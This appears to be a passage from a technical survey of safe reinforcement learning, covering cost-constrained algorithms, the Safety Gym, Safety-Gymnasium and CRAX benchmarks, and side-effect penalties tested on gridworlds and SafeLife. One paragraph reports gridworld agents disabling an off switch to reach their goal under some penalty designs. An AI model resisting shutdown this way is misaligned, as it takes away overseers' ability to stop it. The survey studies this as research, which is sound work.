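Researchers have changed the constraint in several ways to meet the objection. Suppose 96 runs out of 100 cost 10 each and the other four cost 300. The average is 21.6, which satisfies a limit of 25. A quantile constraint might require 95% of runs to cost no more than 25. This policy passes, since only 4% cost more, and it would pass just as well if those runs cost 3,000. Conditional value at risk over the worst 5% of runs is 242, which reveals the problem. An algorithm can compute it without sorting the runs, from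 the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - t)]}{0.05} \right\},$$

where $C$ is the total cost of a run. At $t = 10$ this gives $10 + 11.6/0.05 = 242$. *TRC* (2023) puts such a limit inside the trust region of CPO. The price of looking at the tail is data, because only five runs in every hundred contribute to the average over the worst 5%.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires apply a utility function to the total cost $C$ and limit the expected utility. They use the excess over a budget $b$, so the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - b)] \le 0$. Under this constraint, runs below the budget no longer offset runs above it. For example, suppose two runs have costs of 0 and 50 and the budget is 25. The average cost equals the budget, so a standard Lagrange multiplier doesn't change. The excesses are 0 and 25, which average 12.5, so with a step size of 0.01 the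 new multiplier rises by 0.125. Since an excess is never negative, this multiplier could never fall, so the algorithm subtracts a small tolerance from the average excess before each update.

The agent now needs to remember how much of its budget it has used. With 20 of its 25 units gone, it should drive more carefully than with none gone, even at the same position and speed. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore add the remaining budget to the state, like the puddle counter, and the best policy depends only on this enlarged state. They also vary the initial budget at random during training, so the user can set it afterwards without retraining the agent. With the new constraint, 9.4% of the car's runs exceeded the budget of 25, down from 36%, and those runs had an average cost of 31. The return was only slightly lower. They acknowledge that the method lacks a theoretical analysis, including any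 guarantee of optimality.

*Saute RL* also tracks the remaining budget, but aims to keep the cost within it on every run rather than on average. In the same car task, its average cost was 0.22 and at least 99% of its runs had zero cost. The few runs with a nonzero cost must therefore have averaged at least 22, which the quantiles do not show.

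## Safety Gym and its successors

Most of the algorithms in the previous section are compared on one family of simulated robot tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the first set of these tasks, Safety Gym. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation of safe exploration, and Safety Gym as the benchmark for measuring progress on it. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

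### The robots, the tasks and the costs

Each environment combines a robot, a task and a level of difficulty, according to the documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The robots are Point, which moves around a flat arena; Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The robot must reach a marked spot in the Goal task, press the right button in Button, and move a box to a marked spot in Push. Level 0 has no constraints, and levels 1 and 2 add obstacles. There are 27 environments in total, 18 of them with constraints.

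The most relevant obstacles here are hazards and vases. Hazards are circular patches of floor that the robot can drive through, but it incurs a cost on every step it spends inside one. Vases are light blocks that the robot can knock around, and it incurs a cost when it touches one or when one is moving. By default, a step costs 1 if any of these things happens and 0 otherwise, so the cost of an episode is the number of steps with a violation. Episodes usually last 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, which allows violations on an average of 2.5% of steps.

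Here is a made-up episode that comes out exactly at the limit:

| Event | Steps in a hazard | Steps touching a vase | Steps with a vase moving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives across the middle of a hazard | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Clips the edge of another | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Crosses a third off-centre | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Bumps a vase, which slides on | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 5 | 25 |

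The three middle columns add up to 27, but the vase was already moving on the two steps when the robot touched it, and each of those steps counts only once. Measurements by Moghimi and Ávila Pires show the same overlap. On level 2 of the car's Goal task, one of their agents averaged 6.55 for hazards, 0.82 for touching vases and 5.92 for moving them. These add up to 13.29, but the agent's total cost was 12.45. The difference of 0.84 is almost exactly the cost of touching vases.

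After the vase comes to rest against the far wall, the episode continues, and the robot incurs no cost for the vase's new position.

Safety Gym evaluates an algorithm by the average return of its final policy, the average episode cost of that policy and the average cost per step over all of training. The last measure can distinguish between agents whose final policies are equally safe. Suppose two agents train for 10 million steps and both finish with an episode cost of 25, but one incurs a total cost of 300,000 during training and the other 1.2 million. Their average costs per step are 0.03 and 0.12. An agent that stayed at the limit of 25 from the first episode would average 0.025.

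### Why CPO did worse than its theory

In the first comparison, Ray and colleagues trained agents with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost, with Lagrangian versions of both, and with CPO. CPO did no better than the simple Lagrangian agents. Achiam, who had led the work on CPO, then turned to the PID Lagrangian method.

A rerun from 2026 shows a similar weakness. Belouadah and colleagues trained CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO for 10 million steps on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25:

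| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 22.58 | 26.9 | 21.78 | 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 26.67 | 27.4 | 27.70 | 26.8 |
| PointButton | 7.02 | 25.0 | 9.05 | 24.1 |
| CarButton | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.52 | 25.8 |

CPO exceeds the limit on three tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds it on two of them, by less each time. CPO does better on running tasks with a speed limit, where its cost is 19.6 for a four-legged robot and 18.3 for a humanoid.

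Belouadah and colleagues attribute the practical trouble with trust-region methods to the computation they require and their sensitivity to approximation errors. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and CPO always underestimates the next policy's cost by 2. A step that should keep the cost at 25 then raises it to 27. The next update should bring the cost back to 25, but the same error leaves it at 27. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit. Real errors vary from update to update, but a persistent bias would explain costs that settle slightly above the limit, such as 26.9 and 27.4.

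### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji et al. released in 2023, keeps the navigation tasks and adds running tasks in which simulated bodies, such as a humanoid or a one-legged hopper, must not exceed a speed limit. It also includes multi-agent tasks and some manipulation tasks that run on GPUs. OmniSafe, from the same group, is a library of algorithms that lets researchers compare a new method with existing ones in the same code. Both Belouadah et al. and Moghimi and Ávila Pires used it this way.

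Methods implemented in the same codebase may not be equally well tuned. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that their own tuning improved several OmniSafe baselines, for example on the Button tasks. Comparing a new method with baselines run at default settings can therefore make it look better than it is.

Reward and safety also conflict little in the running tasks. A robot with a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second can run at 2.6, incur no cost and lose very little reward. On two of these tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires obtained higher returns than all their baselines with almost no cost, and on most of the running tasks, changing the cost budget hardly changed the return. The navigation tasks are a better test because a detour around a hazard takes time.

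### CRAX

Training on Safety-Gymnasium is slow because the simulation runs mostly on CPUs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the approach for GPUs. On three tasks shared by both benchmarks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on one and about a million on the other two. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

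CRAX has eight families of tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, and eight kinds of body. Four of the families descend from Safety-Gymnasium: reaching goals, pushing a block, circling a point and running under a speed limit. In the four new ones, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker steps between hazards, a six-legged spider walks with certain feet off the floor, and a robot arm reaches for a target without passing over marked areas. Every cost is Markovian because it depends on current contacts, distances, heights or speeds.

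Some costs are graded. For a round hazard of radius $r_i$ whose centre is at distance $d_i$ from the robot, the cost per step is

$$c_t = c_{\text{prox}} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_i}{r_i}\right).$$

With $c_{\text{prox}} = 1$, the robot from the example episode incurs a cost of 5 instead of 9 if it crosses the middle of a hazard in nine steps, at distances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 radii. If it clips the edge for four steps, at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 radii, the cost is 0.6 instead of 4. The limit is still 25, so the same driving uses up less of it. CRAX also has more hazards in its arenas. Tomilin and colleagues therefore warn against comparing its navigation scores with published ones from Safety-Gymnasium. The speed-limit task for the four-legged robot is similar enough in the two benchmarks to compare. On both, the Lagrangian version of PPO reached a return near 3,000,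 with the cost oscillating around 25.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven safe methods for 500 million steps on all 24 combinations of task and level. A method wins a task if it has the highest return among those with an average cost below 25.

| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Wins | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
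| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the multiplier with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Tracks the remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight during violations | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Bounds the cost of small policy updates | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost updates | 3 | 58% |

P3O and FOCOPS win most often, and PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliably safe, but the win counts can mislead. On level 1 of the Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return of the safe RL methods, 37.2, but PPO-Lagrangian won with 34.3 because FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 exceeded the limit by 0.1, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in these averages. On level 3 of the spider task, P3O won with a return of 0.1. PPO earned 15.6 there by ignoring the cost, and the other methods within the limit earned 0.0, so they were safe because the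 spider hardly walked. Both of PPO's wins came on tasks where the agent stayed within the limit even though its training ignored the cost.

Settings unrelated to safety can affect results more than the choice of safety method. One example is the clipping parameter in PPO and its variants, which restricts how far one update can change the policy. In a sweep on the Push task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return of PPO-Lagrangian from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still close to 25. FOCOPS had scored more than twice as much as PPO-Lagrangian in the main comparison but reached at most 71.2 in any of its own sweeps, so most of its lead on this task came from the clipping setting.

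PPO-Sauté did badly in CRAX, although the *Saute RL* experiments reported almost no cost on a car task. This may be because the method is sensitive to the discount it applies to the budget. In the sweep, it ignored the constraint at one discount value, with costs of 84 to 102, and at another it satisfied the constraint but earned little or no reward on most tasks.

The number of training runs also affects how precise the scores are. Tomilin and colleagues ran every level 1 experiment with 20 random seeds and measured the 95% confidence interval around the average score. The interval extended about 90% of the average in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Belouadah and colleagues, Moghimi and Ávila Pires, and *SGPC* all used five seeds. On CRAX's hardest tasks, intervals of about 30% remained even with 20 seeds.

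All these results come from agents given exact readings of position and distance. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the agents camera images instead, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight level 1 tasks. On the other three, returns fell and the limit became harder to meet.

### Scores on shared tasks in 2026

Belouadah et al. and *SGPC* report results on tasks with the same names and the same cost limit of 25. Both ran the baselines themselves with five seeds. Belouadah et al. trained for 10 million steps on these tasks, and *SGPC* trained for 3 million. Each cell below shows return, then cost.

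| Algorithm | Training steps | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 10 million | 23.8 / 23.7 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PPO with PID control | 10 million | 6.4 / 25.1 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 1.4 / 24.0 |
| CPO | 3 million | 7.1 / 19.4 | 12.1 / 29.6 | 12.0 / 31.1 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 3 million | 20.6 / 21.3 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 32.6 / 26.9 |
| SAC with PID control | 3 million | 26.2 / 26.5 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 33.2 / 22.0 |
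| SAC with SGPC | 3 million | 25.6 / 12.6 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

CPO scores 7.1 on PointGoal after 3 million steps, against 22.58 in the longer runs. *SGPC* notes that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped. PID control performs very badly in one set of runs and is among the best methods in the other. The main difference is probably the underlying learner. SAC stores its experience and reuses it many times, while PPO discards each batch after an update, which would also explain why most of the SAC agents earn more in less than a third of the steps. The evaluations differ too, since *SGPC* averages 500 test episodes after training, whereas Belouadah and colleagues average the middle half of the results from the last 100 rounds of training. *SGPC* specifies level 1 for these tasks, while the other results table gives no level. Methods can be compared within each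 paper but not ranked across both.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that, among earlier methods with an average cost below 25 on level 1 of CarGoal, the best return was 29.08 with a learned model of the environment and 22.09 without one. Their own method, which penalises only the cost above the budget, earned 33.3 at an average cost of 11.0. An ordinary Lagrangian agent that they built from the same components, but without the memory of past cost, earned 36.7 at a cost of 19.2. By the benchmark's rule the ordinary agent is better, because both stay within the limit on average and it has the higher return. However, it exceeded the budget in 29% of its episodes, about three times as often as their method, so someone concerned with the safety of each episode might prefer theirs.

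### Optimising a given cost and discovering one

In all these benchmarks, the environment reports the cost to the agent at every step. They test how well an algorithm earns reward while keeping a harm specified by the designer under a limit, but not whether an agent can discover harms the designer did not specify.

This design makes failures easier to diagnose. If an agent knocks over vases although every collision is penalised, the fault lies with the optimiser. If the agent had to learn from feedback to avoid vases, the failure could come from the optimiser, the feedback or the way the agent generalises from it, and one score could not distinguish them. The design also suits many real harms that are easy to specify, such as driving too fast or entering a closed area. Its results are relevant even to agents that learn a penalty from people, because those agents still have to optimise against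 it. An algorithm that reaches a cost of 33.3 against a limit of 25 when the cost is specified exactly is unlikely to do better when the cost is estimated.

The agent starts without knowing which behaviour is costly. Tomilin and colleagues give this as the reason all four methods whose training they examined violated the limit on the pushing and circling tasks. But the agent learns from a signal that is immediate, free of error and present at every step. People watching a robot would not provide such a signal, because they would miss some of the damage, disagree about the rest and eventually stop watching.

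The signal also arrives only after the harm has occurred. This is a problem for OpenAI's goal of a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any, because a car with no other source of information can learn to avoid crashes only by crashing. In CRAX's speed-limit task for the humanoid, three of the four methods exceeded the limit during training, although all four ended within it. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself.

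If a designer forgets to specify the cost, PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO and CPO no longer differ in how they handle cost. The measured cost is always 0, which is 25 below the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0 stays there and PPO-Lagrangian trains exactly as PPO does. CRPO never takes a cost-reducing step, and every policy satisfies CPO's constraint.

In CRAX's results for level 1 of the Goal task, PPO, which ignores the safety cost, had a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the cost during training, had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. It therefore reduced the cost by three quarters while giving up about 6% of the return. This improvement comes entirely from information that the designer supplied.

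The partial case, in which the designer specifies some harms and omits others, is probably more common. In CRAX's Push task, for example, the robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard, but not when the block it pushes enters one. If the hazards were flower beds, a robot could push a crate through them and incur no safety cost, as long as it drove around them itself.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide some evidence of how agents use such freedom. On level 2 of CarGoal, they set separate budgets for hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three budgets at 0, the agent had a return of −0.33 and a cost of 1.67 for moving vases. When they raised only the budget for moving vases to 25, the return rose to 6.58 and the cost of moving vases to 5.16. That agent still received a cost for moving vases, whereas an agent that has never received a cost for vases has, in effect, an unlimited budget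 for them.

If researchers withheld one of the costs during training but still recorded it, any of these environments could test whether an agent discovers a harm it isn't penalized for. The agent could then do well only by avoiding the harm with the help of something else, such as human feedback or a general reluctance to disturb its surroundings. SafeLife, a benchmark built on a grid of living cells, works this way, since its agents receive no penalty for the damage it later scores them on.

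## Penalties for departing from a baseline, tested on gridworlds and SafeLife

A designer who cannot list the harms in advance can still penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such penalties in a general form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

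Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. The designer has to choose a baseline and a deviation measure, but doesn't have to mention vases, puddles or anything else the agent might damage.

The penalty must permit the changes that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues contrast two robots. The first can cross a room by breaking a vase or by going around it, and the second has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the detour around the vase reduces the reward by 1, the omelette earns a reward of 50, and breaking the vase or the eggs incurs a total penalty of 3. The first robot then takes the detour, and the second breaks the eggs. A hard constraint against irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large its reward.

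### What to compare the world with

Krakovna and colleagues consider three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action.

Two small gridworlds show why the choice matters. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it on arrival, while the agent walks to a goal square. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. Suppose the customer has eaten the sushi and, some time ago, the agent rescued the vase:

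| State | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Eaten | Intact, off the belt |
| Starting-state baseline | On the belt | Intact, on the belt |
| Inaction baseline | Eaten | Broken |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Eaten | Intact, off the belt |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized when a customer eats lunch, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized on every step for having rescued the vase, so it can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. They call this offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the rescue later brings no benefit.

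A comparison of the present states alone would miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting from both the actual state and the baseline state. They average the value $V_x$ of each goal $x$ along these inaction rollouts:

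$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\bigl(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\bigr),$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction. Take a goal that is worth 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the vase breaks after two steps, the rollout from the actual state is worth $0.01 \times (1 + 0.99) \approx 0.02$. The rollout from the baseline, in which the vase never went on the belt, is worth 1. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for a loss of 0.98 as soon as it puts the vase down.

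The stepwise baseline also has failures. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent must open a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not cancel the penalty. If the measure counts changes in either direction, closing the door even incurs a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

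Doing nothing can also be dangerous. The 2018 paper notes that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent judged against that baseline would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might take its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive option.

### How far apart two states are

The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

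$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering and only irreversible changes count.

The unreachability measure is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which is the average loss of reachability over all states:

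$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \max\bigl(0,\ R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z)\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of states and $z$ runs over all of them.

The two measures lead to different behavior in the Box gridworld. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. The agent can't return to the exact starting state after either push, because even if it moves the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box. Suppose the corner push makes 60% of all states unreachable and the push to the right 5%, the safe path loses 2 more reward because it takes longer, and $\beta$ is 10. If the agent incurs each penalty once, then under relative reachability it loses 6 with the corner push and $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$ on the safe path. Under unreachability it loses 10 and 12, so it pushes the box into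 the corner.

The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, but more slowly as damage accumulates. In a room with ten vases, each intact or broken, every combination counts as one state, and the agent can reach all 1,024 at the start. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5, and breaking two raises it to 0.75. Breaking all ten gives 0.999, only about twice the figure for one vase, and the last vase adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, as learned from human feedback, and this could correct the problem.

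Their experiments also include attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, which replaces the states with a set of arbitrary reward functions and measures how much reward the agent could still earn under each. It usually takes the absolute difference, so it counts gains as well as losses, while relative reachability counts only decreases.

### Which combinations pass

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure. The table lists the gridworlds in which each combination led to the undesirable behaviour.

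| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also Vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only decreases | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase, though not on every run when counting only decreases | None |

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes Sushi only because the penalty is always 1. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always unreachable.

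An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so those two worlds mainly test whether a penalty introduces harm that the agent would usually avoid without it. A penalty could prevent much harm only in Box, where the agent without one scored 0. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wants. A pass therefore means that at least one of the eight weights works. A designer without such a measure would have to choose the weight some other way.

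Another gridworld has an off switch that the agent can disable to reach its goal before the episode ends. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases, but not when it counted increases too. An agent that stays on can do more than one that has been shut off, and a penalty on decreases alone does not count this gain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also gives the agent less incentive to make desirable changes.

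### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the idea that designers usually specify a reward, watch what happens and correct it. An agent that has destroyed something the correct reward depends on makes the correction useless. They found that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves its ability to pursue the correct one too, even though nobody has told it what that is. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), appears in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, as

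$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The agent trains on the reward $R'$, $R_1, \dots, R_n$ are auxiliary reward functions, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can earn under $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight rather than a Lagrange multiplier.

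Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and doing nothing has a Q-value of 12. A step sideways with a value of 11.9 incurs a penalty of 0.01. Destroying a nearby pattern lowers the value to 7 and incurs a penalty of 0.5. An action that raised the value to 17 would also incur a penalty of 0.5. If the agent is on its way to a reward of 1 and discounts by 0.97 per step, a three-step detour reduces its return by about 0.09 through delay and 0.03 through penalties, so it goes around the pattern.

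Turner and colleagues prove that moves the agent can easily reverse change little. If the agent can get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$, this bound is 1 for neighbouring squares and about 2.9 for squares three steps apart, compared with a maximum of 33. Permanent damage has no bound lower than that maximum.

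AUP was originally a method for gridworlds with dozens of states, far fewer than the billions in SafeLife. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that variants of AUP compared favourably with a reachability method in those gridworlds.

### SafeLife

SafeLife builds on the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is empty or holds a live cell. An empty square with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies, and everything else stays as it is. A 2 × 2 block is stable because each of its cells has three live neighbours. If an agent removes one cell and walks away, the block grows back because the gap has three live neighbours, but if it removes two adjacent cells, the remaining two die.

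The agent walks around this world and can create or destroy the cells next to it. Those cells do not otherwise die or come to life while it is beside them. The agent earns 3 points for each live cell it adds on a blue goal square, 1 point for each red cell it removes and 1 point for reaching the exit. Green cells earn it no points, and many green patterns are fragile. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

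Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the level the agent leaves behind with a copy in which it never acted. They let both run for 1,000 more steps and average each, so that a cell alive half the time counts as half a cell. The score is the smallest total penalty for turning one average into the other. Moving a cell by $x$ squares adds $\tanh(x/5)$, and adding or removing one adds 1. A green cell that ends up one square away thus adds 0.20, and one five squares away adds 0.76. Destroying a four-cell block with nothing else nearby adds 4, which is also Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb for disturbing one pattern. Wainwright and Eckersley warn against training on this score, because an agent that has learned to spare green cells has not learned to avoid side effects in general.

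As a simple comparison, they trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. The table gives results from two of their tasks, with performance and damage as fractions of the maximum possible.

| Task | Penalty weight | Performance | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
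| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The penalty makes the agent safer but worse at its task in levels without spawners. When spawners are present, it increases damage to yellow patterns tenfold, because every new yellow cell is a departure from the starting state and the agent can prevent these departures by destroying what produces the cells. The agent interfered in the same way in the sushi restaurant, which is a much smaller world. In levels where the agent only had to walk to the exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels it completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to green patterns.

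Turner and colleagues then compared AUP with PPO, which had no penalty, and with the starting-state penalty. The AUP agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent had seen on the screen into a single number. That number, which has no designed meaning, was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to predict how much of this reward each action would let it collect. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task with the AUP penalty while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

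| Task | AUP side effects, relative to PPO | AUP reward | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Higher than PPO | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | Similar to PPO | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
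| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO | Usually no reward |

AUP's clearest advantage is in levels with spawners, where the world changes by itself. In static levels, the simpler penalty, which compares the current state with the starting state, often led to less harm. This is unsurprising because that comparison comes close to the benchmark's own measure of damage. AUP was more useful in those levels because it let the agent push crates around with little penalty. Oddly, an agent with a penalty earned more reward than one without. Turner and colleagues suspect that the auxiliary reward happened to speed up learning.

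These results need some caution because Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels used for training, usually eight at a time, and the results depended on which levels the generator produced. They also tuned the settings only on the easy creation task, where AUP then did best. On that task, AUP's side effects were 28% of PPO's in the main experiment but just over half of PPO's in a later sweep with the default settings. In the sweep, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. But AUP still beat PPO when every episode used a new level, and with a richer encoding of the screen it could do so without losing reward.

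The penalty weight has a narrow useful range. At a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Nobody has fully explained why one auxiliary reward is enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern reduces what the agent can achieve under most rewards, so almost any single reward is enough to detect the loss. That doesn't explain their finding that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one.

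### Future tasks and other people

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar penalty by assuming that the agent will get another, unknown task in the same world after this one. The agent therefore receives a bonus for being able to reach each possible goal state. This bonus alone leads to interference, since an agent that may later need the sushi should stop the customer from eating it. To prevent this, the paper adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start, and the real agent gets the bonus for a goal only once both have reached it. In a deterministic world, if the agent is $n$ steps from the goal and the idle agent is $n'$ steps from it, the goal adds $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ to the bonus, so the agent gains nothing from being closer than it would have been by default. In such worlds, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with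 the inaction baseline. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, agents with no bonus caused two side effects per episode, as did agents rewarded only for keeping the starting state reachable. The future-task agent caused none, and a neural-network approximation of it caused 0.53. In a version with three boxes, which was too large for the exact method, the approximation caused 1.04 instead of 3.

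All these methods measure what the agent could still do, which may be a poor guide to what matters to anyone else. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) instead adds the expected return of whoever uses the world next to the agent's final reward. In its kitchen example, an agent that ignores others takes its ingredients and leaves the fridge open, which ruins the food for the next cook. A bonus for the agent's own future tasks protects the food equally well if the next cook has the same abilities as the agent, but the considerate agent sometimes does better if their abilities differ. The considerate agent may also do favours for the next cook. A designer who wants it only to avoid harm can replace each person's value $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so that improvements on the starting state $s_0$ add no reward. The method requires someone to supply a probability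 distribution over what other people value. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing method to some side effects on what others know or believe.

### Are these penalties Markovian?

Whether a penalty for departing from a baseline counts as a Markovian cost depends mainly on the baseline, even though the agent incurs the penalty step by step, as it would a Markovian cost.

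AUP's penalty is Markovian. In the SafeLife experiments, the auxiliary Q-function is fixed once the agent starts training with the penalty, so the penalty depends only on the current state and action. A designer could pass it to any CMDP algorithm as $c(s,a)$. A penalty that uses the stepwise inaction baseline is also Markovian, because the previous state and the last action determine the probabilities of everything it compares, including the inaction rollouts.

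A penalty with the starting-state baseline is Markovian if every episode begins in the same state. In SafeLife, each level begins differently, and the agents see only the current state of the grid. The same grid can therefore incur different penalties in two levels, because the penalty depends on how each level began.

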